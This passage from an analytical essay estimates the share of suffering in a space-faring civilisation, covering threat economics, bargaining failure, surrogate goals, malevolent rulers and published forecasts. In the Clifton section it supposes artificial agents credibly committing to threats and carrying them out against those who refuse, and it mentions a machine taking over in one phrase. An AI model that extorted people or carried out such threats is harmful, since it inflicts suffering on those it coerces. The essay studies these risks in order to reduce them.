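Kevin Kohler, whose 2019 analysis Gottlieb uses, drew on the histories of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to estimate how far a government can reach. He put the limit at about three months for a message to arrive and six months for an army. Mars falls within this limit, but Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away. Even if a ship could travel at one and a half times the speed of light, it would take almost three years to get there.

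Ćirković is less worried about delays of years or decades, especially if people live much longer. Exchanging messages with Proxima Centauri takes 8.4 years. People would have to live about 1,200 years for that wait to take up the same share of their lives as a six-month exchange does in a 70-year life. But digital minds that thought a thousand times faster than we do would experience the wait as 8,400 years.

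Torres, however, has in mind a government that responds to events. Settlers could instead take a fixed constitution with them, along with machines to enforce it on every new world, so no messages would have to travel between stars. But the founders would need to choose the right rules before anyone left, and later generations might be unable to correct a mistake.

Ćirković argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage. They could watch the attackers approach, gather all their forces in one place, and destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Plunder would also be pointless, because even if people had settled 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, billions of other stars would remain undefended. Distance also helps defenders by making the attackers' information out of date. If an attacker 20 light-years away sends a fleet at a quarter of the speed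 of light, its information about the target will be 100 years old when the fleet arrives. If the target's economy grows by 2 percent a year, it will be seven times as large as that information indicated.

Ćirković also expects interstellar travel always to be a heavy drain on resources, which is doubtful for a civilization large enough to matter here. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a quarter of the speed of light carries about 3 × 10²¹ joules, or roughly five years of the world's present energy use. The Sun emits that much in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. Destroying an entire galaxy, which Torres considers possible, would take far more energy. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take as much as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. But a single fast ship could do terrible damage to a planet, so destruction between stars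 might take few resources even though conquest looks very hard.

Gottlieb thinks Torres and Deudney may have found a real problem, but that they need to compare it with the dangers of staying on Earth. Bases across the solar system might make it easier to direct asteroids at Earth, but they would also make it easier to stop natural ones, so the total risk of an impact could rise or fall.

### What war would do to the share

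War does not have to raise the share of suffering. If a weapon instantly killed a tenth of a civilization, and the victims were typical of the population, happiness and suffering would both fall by a tenth and the share would stay the same. Torres imagines a colony that tries to end all suffering by killing every creature that can suffer. If it did so painlessly, total suffering would fall to zero. The Nautilus article concludes that colonization could make human annihilation more likely, which is a forecast about survival rather than suffering.

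War raises the share of suffering through injury, hunger, grief, captivity and fear. If one settled world in a thousand is at war at any time, and its people do nothing but suffer, the share rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. Fear could matter more, because it can spread to worlds where nobody is fighting. Torres expects civilizations to live in "perpetual anxiety" between wars, which would affect most of the population if it were true everywhere. Danaher's isolated colonies, however, would have little to fear.

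### When a threat pays

Distance protects people from armies much better than from threats. A faction could create suffering on its own territory and tell a distant civilization about it by radio. The advantages Ćirković attributes to defenders would then protect the faction from anyone who wanted to stop it. The faction would have to demand something that could cross the distance, such as a scientific design or a promise to leave certain stars alone.

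Suppose a threatener demands 10 units of resources from a target who cares about suffering. If the target refuses, the threatener will spend 2 units creating suffering that the target considers as bad as losing 50 units. The target does better by giving in if the chance that the threatener will carry out the threat is above 10/50, or 20 percent.

Let p be the fraction of targets who pay, g the threatener's gain from a payment, and k the price of carrying out the threat. If threateners always carry out their threats when targets refuse, a threat gains them pg − (1 − p)k on average. It is profitable when

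p > k/(g + k).

In the example this is 2/12, so making threats is profitable if more than one target in six gives in. The table assumes that threateners know p, have 1,000 opportunities, and make a threat whenever it is profitable.

| Targets who pay | Average gain per threat | Threats made | Threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 4 | 1,000 | 500 |
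| 20% | 0.4 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A forecast of suffering depends on the table's last column. In the top row, everyone is blackmailed, but no threats are carried out. As more targets refuse, more threats are carried out, until so few targets give in that threateners stop trying. Suffering is greatest just before that point, when almost five threats in six fail but enough targets still give in to make threatening worthwhile. Campaigns to persuade targets to resist could therefore increase suffering if they only partly succeeded.

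Successful threats can also affect the share of suffering, because they move resources from people who care about suffering to people willing to create it. The first group may have meant to spend those resources on making others happy.

A threatener who carries out a threat after a refusal loses 2 units and gains nothing in that case. Threateners who think only about the present would therefore back down, and targets who knew this would refuse the demand. To be believed, a threatener needs a reputation to protect, a machine that will carry out the threat automatically, or a real wish to see the target punished. Targets also have reason to look beyond a single case. Giving up 10 units is better than losing 50, but not if it invites five more demands of the same size.

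### Why bargaining fails

If both sides know exactly what will happen, they should be able to avoid the outcome that is worst for both. Jesse Clifton, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, focused a 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, on failures to avoid such outcomes. It builds partly on work by political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states fight when war destroys things both could have kept.

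Suppose two factions dispute 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would use up 20 units of each side's own resources. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 units from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. But if each wrongly believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 75 − 20 = 55 units from war, and no division of 100 units can give both that much. They will fight even though a peaceful division would leave both better off.

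Such mistakes are hard to correct through talk, since each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Bargaining can also fail because a side cannot make a believable promise. A small colony that will soon be powerful may sincerely offer to leave its neighbour alone, but the neighbour has no guarantee that the colony will keep its word once it is stronger. Factions may also commit to demands too early. If two factions have each irrevocably committed to taking at least 60 of the 100 units, no division can satisfy both.

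In the threat example, the same thing happens when a threatener who always carries out threats meets a target who never pays. Suppose only 10 percent of targets will pay, but threateners believe 20 percent will. They will make all 1,000 threats and carry out 900 of them, which is worse than any row in the table.

Clifton considers whether artificial agents could avoid conflict better than people, for example by letting each other inspect their code. An agent that could prove how strong it was, or that it would keep a promise, could avoid many wars. But it could also prove that it would carry out a threat. Targets who had doubted the threat might then give in, and the agent would carry it out against those committed to refusing. Better technology for making commitments could therefore raise or lower suffering.

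The bargains that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for carry the same risk, because the freedom to make binding deals also allows extortion.

### Ways to make threats harmless

The simplest defence is never to give in and to make sure everyone knows it. In the table, this works once fewer than one in six targets give in. It works badly if only some targets adopt the policy, or if threateners doubt their resolve and test it.

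Bystanders could help by punishing anyone who makes a threat. A penalty of 10 units would remove the gain from making threats, even if every target gave in. Such a norm works only if bystanders can reach the threatener, which is realistic within a solar system. Between stars, they might be able to do little more than stop sharing knowledge with the threatener.

Tobias Baumann has proposed making threats against artificial agents less harmful by giving the agents a surrogate goal, an additional aim that has nothing to do with suffering, such as preventing the existence of platinum spheres of one exact diameter. The agent would dislike such a sphere as much as the suffering it already wants to prevent, and would respond to threats about either in the same way. If a sphere is slightly easier to produce than the suffering, threateners will prefer to threaten with spheres. When a threat fails,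 they carry it out by making a sphere, which hurts nobody.

Suppose the sphere takes 1 unit of resources instead of 2. Threats then become profitable when more than one target in eleven gives in, rather than one in six. If a tenth of targets give in, threats that were unprofitable become profitable. Threateners make 1,000 threats and carry out 900, all of them harmless. The agents lose more resources to blackmail than they would have without the surrogate goal, but the threats create no suffering.

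The agent has to truly care about preventing the spheres. If it would make concessions to prevent suffering but not to prevent spheres, threateners will go back to threatening suffering. People can't easily change their own values like this, though designers might be able to do it for an artificial agent. Agents without surrogate goals remain vulnerable, and a surrogate goal doesn't stop someone who wants the suffering for its own sake.

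### Cruelty, revenge and punishment

Few people are seriously sadistic, but the suffering share depends on what such people control. Suppose that in the civilization with a suffering share of 1 percent, one person in 10,000 spends everything they own on dolorium, with the same yield as before. If everyone owns an equal amount, this uses only 0.01 percent of all resources but raises the share to 10 percent. On Earth, a sadist can't do anything like this, because victims are hard to obtain and the police would intervene. Both obstacles would be weaker for someone with a private star system and the ability to create minds.

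Althaus and Baumann studied cruel people in power in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people who score very high on traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others, and give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples. Ruthlessness and a hunger for status help people rise in many political systems, so malevolence is probably more common among rulers than among other people. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, and making institutions harder for malevolent people to capture.

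Gottlieb distinguishes sadists from people who cause suffering because their ideology leads them to think it is right. The second group could be much larger, since a popular movement can recruit people who are ordinarily kind. Fanatics also fit badly into a bargaining model because they may carry out threats that gain them nothing and refuse demands that anyone else would accept. Two fanatical groups that meet are therefore especially likely to end up with the worst outcome. In the replicator model, fanatics could outgrow altruists if they spread faster.

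Ćirković doubts that fanatics would wage holy wars between stars. Broadcasting a belief takes far fewer resources than sending an army, and he observes that religion today spreads more through television preachers than through crusades. He also expects people to become better at resisting dangerous ideas, as computers have become better at resisting viruses. This is a fair argument against wars of conversion. But a movement could hurt its own members and prisoners without conquering anyone, and Kovic's reactionary colonies might go to space for the freedom to do so. If such groups held one star in a thousand and used 1 percent of its energy for dolorium, they would raise the civilization's suffering share from 1 to 2 percent.

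Many people approve of revenge and punishment. Most societies think some wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and several major religions teach that some people will suffer forever. Death currently limits any sentence, but a digital prisoner who ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand years of punishment in one year, and the jailer could then restart the prisoner from a backup. Ćirković mentions that people already discuss eternal punishment on the internet without any reference to space. Expansion would supply the resources for such punishment, but the idea does not depend on expansion.

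### How political structure affects the scaling

Whether hostile encounters raise the share of suffering depends on how fast their number grows relative to the population. The table shows the effect of a civilization becoming a thousand times larger, assuming that every encounter causes the same amount of suffering and that the number of factions grows in proportion to the population, except in the cases where one government or two blocs rule everyone.

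| Political structure | Growth in hostile encounters | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| One government with no rivals | none | 0 |
| Two blocs that clash along a shared border | 100-fold | 2/3 |
| Separated regions that deal only with neighbours | 1,000-fold | 1 |
| Many factions that all deal with each other | about a million-fold | 2 |

The figure for two blocs assumes that people settle space evenly in all directions, so population grows with volume, while the border between the blocs grows only with area. If happiness grows in step with population, conflict lowers the share of suffering in the first two cases, leaves it unchanged in the third and raises it in the fourth. Total suffering from conflict grows in every case except the first.

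Growth with an exponent of 2 could not continue for long. If pressuring each rival took a thousandth of a faction's resources, 1,000 rivals would use up all of them, and suffering could then grow only in step with resources. A faction could also use one act of cruelty to threaten everyone who heard about it, so it would not need separate victims for each rival.

Light-speed delays push a civilization towards the third case, in which each region has about the same number of neighbours however far settlement extends. This could be an improvement on Earth, where any major power can reach any other within an hour. Ćirković argues that people who become very different from each other are more likely to fight if they share a planet. The danger may be greatest at intermediate distances, where colonies are far enough apart to develop different loyalties but close enough to attack each other. Kovic's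 wars of independence would take place at this range.

A single government, or Leviathan, would prevent wars between factions, but it could be cruel itself. Ćirković argues that the worst atrocities in history, including the Holocaust and the purges under Stalin and Mao, came from attempts to impose uniformity. He considers a Leviathan more frightening than the diversity it would control.

*Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb 2022) gives a reason to expect tyrannies to be good at settling space. Voters care little about distant generations. In a 1992 telephone survey, Americans valued saving one life today as highly as saving 45 lives in a hundred years. A totalitarian party that wanted to rule forever would be more patient, and it could force its population to do the work. So patience, which Christiano expected to favour altruists, could also favour tyrants.

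Until now, death has limited the damage tyrants can do. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners from the labour camps. If a ruler did not age, or left a machine to enforce his wishes, no successor could ever change course.

The next table compares a single ruler with a million equal and independent ones. It assumes that cruel rulers spend all their resources on dolorium and that the suffering share under other rulers is 1 percent.

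| Rulers | Chance that a given ruler is cruel | Expected share | Share of expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% | 10% |
| A million | 1 in 100 | 91% | 91% |
| One | 1 in 100 | 2% | 91% |

With a million rulers, some are almost certain to be cruel, and dolorium produces suffering so efficiently that a few of them can dominate the total. With a single ruler, as with a single superintelligence, the outcome is either nearly all suffering or nearly none. If each ruler is equally likely to be cruel, the expected share of suffering is much lower with one ruler than with a million, but suffering's share of the expected totals is the same. This comparison leaves out the possibility that independent rulers would restrain each other, which would favour having a million rulers.

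The chance that a ruler is cruel may not stay the same, however, because a position with control over everything will attract people who want that control. If a sole ruler is therefore a hundred times as likely to be cruel, moving from a million rulers to one lowers the expected share from 10 percent to 2 percent and raises the share of expected totals from 10 percent to 91 percent.

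## Published estimates and what they measure

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of the share of suffering in an expanding civilization. People have instead estimated the chance that total suffering will rise, the chance that suffering will exceed happiness, and whether the future will be good on balance. Some of these estimates put limits on the share, but the quantities are easy to confuse.

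Brian Tomasik asked for the probability that human-inspired colonization of space would cause "net suffering". Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, took this to mean more suffering than happiness and answered 1 percent. He added that he would answer 99 percent if Tomasik meant more suffering than there was before colonization. Tomasik had been thinking of suffering alone, and he reworded the question to ask whether colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents.

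### Whether suffering will rise, and whether it will exceed happiness

Tomasik puts the chance that colonization will cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 percent, and the chance of the reverse at about 30 percent. Tomasik is more pessimistic than Stafforini but less sure that suffering will increase, probably because they use different baselines. Stafforini compares the future with the amount of suffering before colonization, whereas Tomasik subtracts whatever suffering colonists would prevent, including any they might find on other planets.

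Tomasik's 70 percent is the probability that colonization increases suffering, and it does not measure the size of the change. If colonization would either add or remove one unit of suffering, the expected change is 0.7 − 0.3, an increase of 0.4 units. If the possible increase were 100 units instead of one, the expected change would be an increase of 69.7 units. If only the possible decrease were 100 units, it would be a decrease of 29.3 units. Tomasik argues that life uses very little of a star's energy, which makes a very large increase more plausible than a very large decrease, but the 70 percent does not reflect this. The 70 percent also leaves out happiness, so it is compatible with any share of suffering.

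Tomasik has separately put the chance that a colonized future would contain more suffering than happiness at slightly below 50 percent, weighing the two as a typical classical utilitarian would. He started from 50 percent because he could not tell which would predominate in a random collection of minds. Happiness is more likely to predominate if people are kind or have enough power to look after themselves, and less likely if a few control a powerless majority.

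The probability that suffering will exceed happiness is the closest published estimate to a forecast of suffering's share, because suffering exceeds happiness exactly when its share is above one half. Call this probability p. The expected share is lowest, at about p/2, if the share is just over one half in the futures where suffering exceeds happiness and zero in the others. It is highest, at about (1 + p)/2, if the first group of futures contains only suffering and the share is just under one half in the others. Tomasik's estimate of about 50 percent is therefore consistent with an expected share anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. Stafforini's 1 percent is consistent with anything from 0.5 to 50.5 percent, so even his confident answer does not imply that the expected share is small.

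Stafforini later withdrew both of his numbers and asked people to put very little weight on them.

### A higher ratio than in Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik claims that the expected ratio of suffering to happiness in a post-human future is "far higher" than in Le Guin's city, but he gives no number.

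Le Guin mentions thousands of happy people. If there are ten thousand, the one suffering child is about 0.01 percent of the population. If the child's suffering is a hundred times as intense as each citizen's happiness, suffering's share weighted by intensity is about 1 percent.

By headcount, a civilization in which 99.9 percent of beings were happy would still have ten times the suffering share of Omelas. The women in Kahneman and Krueger's study spent 17.7 percent of their time in an unpleasant state. If that were typical of everyone, that share of time could fall a hundredfold and still be well above Omelas's 0.01 percent. This makes Tomasik's claim easy to accept, and the claim is compatible with most optimistic forecasts.

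In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of an s-risk in a mostly happy future, the proportion of unhappy beings is a million times lower than in Omelas.

Taken literally, an expected ratio of suffering to happiness is infinite if even one possible future contains suffering and no happiness. It makes more sense to read Tomasik as comparing expected suffering with expected happiness, which corresponds to the share of expected totals.

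### How likely a near-optimal future is

In 2018 Lukas Gloor judged that a colonized future with close to the greatest possible amount of happiness, along with some suffering, was about 40 times less likely than all colonized futures with much less happiness combined. If every colonized future belongs to one of these two groups, the chance that a colonized future is near-optimal is 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent.

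Gloor was inclined to say about a hundred times less likely, but he softened this because other people were more optimistic. He also listed evidence that might raise his estimate of some kind of utopia to about 10 percent, such as many countries banning factory farming, especially for moral reasons, and a major research country tightly regulating certain algorithms to avoid creating sentient minds needlessly.

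The larger group in the 40 to 1 ratio includes futures that are mostly pleasant, so the ratio is not the odds of a bad future. Gloor thinks futures consisting almost entirely of suffering are also very rare. He has said that extremely good outcomes seem much more likely than extremely bad ones, because future people would aim for the good ones. He has also said that one could reasonably treat moderately good and moderately bad outcomes as about equally likely.

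He is pessimistic about utopia partly because many more distinct futures are bad than near-optimal. This is weak evidence, since the count depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The count also doesn't show how likely each kind of future is. Pilots nearly always land on the runway, even though there are many more ways to miss it.

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropic priorities, argued that disappointing futures, in which humanity survives but never fulfills its potential, are about as likely as existential catastrophes, to within a factor of ten. His examples include the persistence of wild animal suffering and never leaving the solar system. Staying in the solar system would probably mean much less total suffering than expansion, so his estimate can't be read as a forecast of suffering.

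### From moral weights to shares

An author who states how heavily suffering must count before the future looks bad has indirectly made a forecast. Suppose someone gives each unit of suffering w times the weight of a unit of happiness and finds that the future comes out exactly neutral. Then wS = H, so the suffering share is

S/(S + H) = S/(S + wS) = 1/(1 + w).

| Weight at which the future is neutral | Suffering share |
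|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |

If the future looks good at a weight of 10, the share of suffering must be below 9.1 percent. If it looks bad at a weight of 1,000, the share must be above about 0.1 percent.

Gloor thinks a moral view should put preventing bad outcomes first if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He sometimes uses 1,000 to be cautious. The formula converts these weights into suffering shares of about 1 percent and 0.1 percent, which are surprisingly low for an author so concerned about suffering.

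However, the conversion requires a common unit for suffering and happiness before weighting, and the same weight for every intensity. Gloor compares only the extremes, so any milder suffering could make the true share higher. The result is a share of expected totals, because the calculation adds up suffering and happiness across all possible futures.

Gloor's cut-off marks the point where a person's priorities should change, which depends partly on how much their efforts can achieve. The most doubtful assumption is that the future is neutral at that point. Suppose the same effort could add a fraction x of expected happiness (H) or remove a fraction y of expected suffering (S), and suffering has weight w. The two are equally valuable when xH = wyS, so H/S = wy/x. At a weight of 100, suffering's share is 1 percent only if x and y are equal. It is about 0.1 percent if y is ten times x, and about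 9 percent if x is ten times y.

A share of about 1 percent is compatible with Gloor's belief that near-optimal futures are rare if those futures are large enough. Suppose each of the 40 less happy futures contains 100 units of experience, half of it suffering, while the near-optimal future contains 200,000 units, of which 0.1 percent is suffering. A forecaster who considers all 41 equally likely would put the expected share at about 49 percent and the share of expected totals (expected suffering divided by expected experience) at about 1 percent.

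### Verdicts on net value

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of space colonization is positive on "the majority, but not overwhelming majority, of welfarist views", which are views that judge outcomes by how well beings fare. They are counting moral views, not estimating a probability.

On a view that weighs suffering and happiness equally, a positive verdict implies only that suffering's share of expected totals is below 50 percent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the verdict would be negative only on views relatively strongly focused on preventing bad things, but they do not say how strongly. If they mean views that give suffering more than 10 times the weight of happiness, suffering's share would be about 9 percent, or about 1 percent if they mean more than 100 times.

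Their overall conclusion about reducing extinction risk is more favourable, ranging from neutral on some moral views to extremely positive on others. It also depends on who else might colonize space and how efforts to prevent extinction could make the world more stable, so one can't infer the share of suffering in a human civilization from it.

Anthis scored each argument about human expansion by how strongly it counts for or against a positive expected value, then combined his scores in different ways. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative about 40 percent, weakly positive about 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages measure how often the different methods gave each result, not how likely Anthis thinks each kind of future is.

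The result depends heavily on how Anthis combines the scores. Adding them gives −7. If he instead uses each score as an exponent of two, so that a score of 10 counts as 1,024 and a score of 1 counts as 2, he gets an average of −410. The choice can also change the sign. For example, three arguments scored +3 and one scored −8 add up to +1, but with powers of two the result is 3 × 8 − 256, or −232.

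Anthis's scores also measure the strength of evidence rather than amounts of happiness or suffering. Very strong evidence that the future will be slightly bad could produce the same total score as weaker evidence that it will be terrible. Anthis treats a unit of good and a unit of bad as equal. So if happiness and suffering were the only good and bad things, and the expected value of the future were actually negative, suffering would make up more than 50 percent of the expected total of the two, but the scores cannot show how much more.

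MacAskill uses a measure he calls Flourishing, the expected value of the future if civilization avoids losing nearly all its value this century. The future could score low on this measure without containing much suffering.

The table sorts the estimates by what they forecast. The last column weights equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, except where it uses Gloor's weights.

| What the estimate forecasts | Author and estimate | What it implies about the share |
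|---|---|---|
| Total suffering | Tomasik: about 70% that colonization causes more than it prevents | Nothing |
| Total suffering | Stafforini: 99% that it rises from its earlier level (withdrawn) | Nothing |
| Ratio of suffering to happiness | Tomasik: far higher than in Omelas | Well above 0.01% by headcount, if Omelas has 10,000 people |
| Chance that suffering exceeds happiness | Tomasik: slightly below 50% | Expected share between about 25% and 75% |
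| Chance that suffering exceeds happiness | Stafforini: 1% (withdrawn) | Expected share between 0.5% and 50.5% |
| Chance of a near-optimal future | Gloor: 40 times less likely than a much less happy one | Nothing without the shares in each kind |
| Weight at which priorities change | Gloor: about 100, or cautiously 1,000 | About 1% or 0.1% of expected totals, if the assumptions hold |
| Net value | Brauner and Grosse-Holz: positive on most welfarist views | Below 50% of expected totals |
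| Net value | Anthis: negative in about 70% of aggregations | Above 50% of expected totals in those cases, if the scores measured amounts |

### What surveys have asked

None of the surveys below asked about the share of suffering after expansion. The closest is Caviola and Saad's, which asked about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Its 67 respondents included specialists in digital minds, artificial intelligence, philosophy and forecasting. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20 percent chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 65 percent chance by 2100. Many respondents expected the systems' combined capacity for welfare to match that of billions of humans soon after the first ones appeared.

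Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have positive or negative welfare overall. They were forecasting the balance between good and bad experience, but only for digital minds in the early years. The sample probably leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading artificial intelligence venues and 838 people chosen to be representative of the United States public. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 was 25 percent among researchers and 30 percent among the public. For 2100, the medians were 70 and 60 percent. These estimates are relevant to how many minds a future civilization might contain, but not to whether those minds would be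 happy.

Attitudes may be a clue to how people would treat digital minds. Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) on surveys of 3,500 United States adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI deserves respectful treatment, but 38 percent supported legal rights for it, and 69 percent supported a ban on creating it. The sample represents adults in one country, most of whom had never had to deal with sentient AI. People express concern for farm animals while buying meat from factory farms, so the 71 percent is weak evidence of what they would do if treating AI well were expensive.

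MacAskill's sources for the chance of surviving this century include *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues how machines that outperform humans at every task would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

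The survey's example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction. A future without humans might contain very little suffering, or a great deal if the machines that replaced them could suffer. The question also covered only humanity, not animals or digital minds, so a researcher could predict an excellent future for humanity while expecting most sentient beings to be miserable.

Anthis has called for a survey about expansion itself, in which 5 to 30 people who have read the literature would score the arguments using ranges rather than single numbers. To forecast the share of suffering, the survey would also have to specify which beings count, how to compare suffering with happiness, and which kind of average to use. Its sample would represent the small group of people who write and read these essays.

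### How far to trust the numbers

Few people have published estimates, and they know each other's work well. Gloor thanked Tomasik and Baumann for comments on the essay containing his estimates, and Brauner and Shulman for comments on a later draft. Anthis thanked Baumann, Brauner, DiGiovanni and Knutsson, and he deliberately moves his estimates towards those of people who disagree with him. Sharing arguments can remove mistakes, but it also makes agreement between the estimates less informative.

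If n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth only 1.2 independent forecasters. Nobody knows the real correlation here, but people who draw on the same few essays could easily share a large error.

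Nobody will be able to check a forecast about a galactic civilization for a very long time, so its author can't improve by learning from the result, as weather forecasters do. Small changes in judgment can also change the numbers a lot, as when Gloor lowered an estimate from 100 to 40 to accommodate more optimistic people.

Even estimates that appear purely factual can depend on moral views. Tomasik's 70 percent estimate depends partly on whether simple parts of computer programs can suffer in a way that matters, and the result of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model changes sign depending on the weight given to small animals. Averaging estimates from people who count different beings therefore gives a figure that does not represent anyone's forecast.

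### Outcomes nobody has thought of

*Should we expect the future to be good* raises the deeper objection that people have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future. Crawford applies this objection to his own model of competing values. Its simple form omits many important factors. If the model instead combines them all into a growth rate for each group's influence, nobody can estimate that rate, especially for later periods, when society may work very differently.

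DiGiovanni developed a related argument in a series of essays in 2025. People are unaware of many possible outcomes and know others only in rough outline, such as "a machine with unfamiliar goals takes over". An expected value should include all these outcomes, but any exact number assigned to them would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni therefore thinks forecasters should often use ranges, which may be too wide to show whether an action does more good than harm.

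Suppose the futures people have thought of have a combined probability of 70 percent and an average suffering share of 20 percent. The remaining 30 percent belongs to futures nobody has imagined, where the share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The expected share is then between 14 and 44 percent. If the share would be 20 percent without expansion, this range doesn't show whether expansion would raise or lower it.

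This problem affects forecasts of the amount of suffering more than forecasts of its share, because a share can't exceed 100 percent and the amount has no comparably tight limit. An unforeseen future could contain billions of times as much suffering as any future that people have described. The direction of change in the amount may be easier to predict than its size, since most ways of adding enormous numbers of minds would add at least some suffering.

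Surprises can differ greatly from what people already know, as factory farming did. It is therefore hard to justify assuming that the unknown futures resemble the known ones, which would again give an expected share of 20 percent. It is just as hard to justify assuming that good and bad surprises will cancel out.

The usual reply is that people have to decide anyway. A government that refuses to estimate the effects of settling space still has to choose whether to fund it, and its choice will favour one side. Anthis cites research on unusually accurate forecasters as evidence that putting numbers on difficult questions can help. But those forecasters mostly answered questions that were resolved within months or a few years, so their success is limited evidence about forecasts for the next million years.

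People who have to decide have good reason to write down a working estimate, because others can then see what it depends on and criticize it. But needing an estimate does not make it more accurate, and a range is sometimes enough. If all the futures in the example are the same size, suffering's share of the expected totals is also between 14 and 44 percent. Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would then consider the future good anywhere in that range, while someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight would consider it bad. A more precise forecast would matter to someone who gives suffering four times the weight, because they would consider the future bad only if the share exceeded 20 percent.
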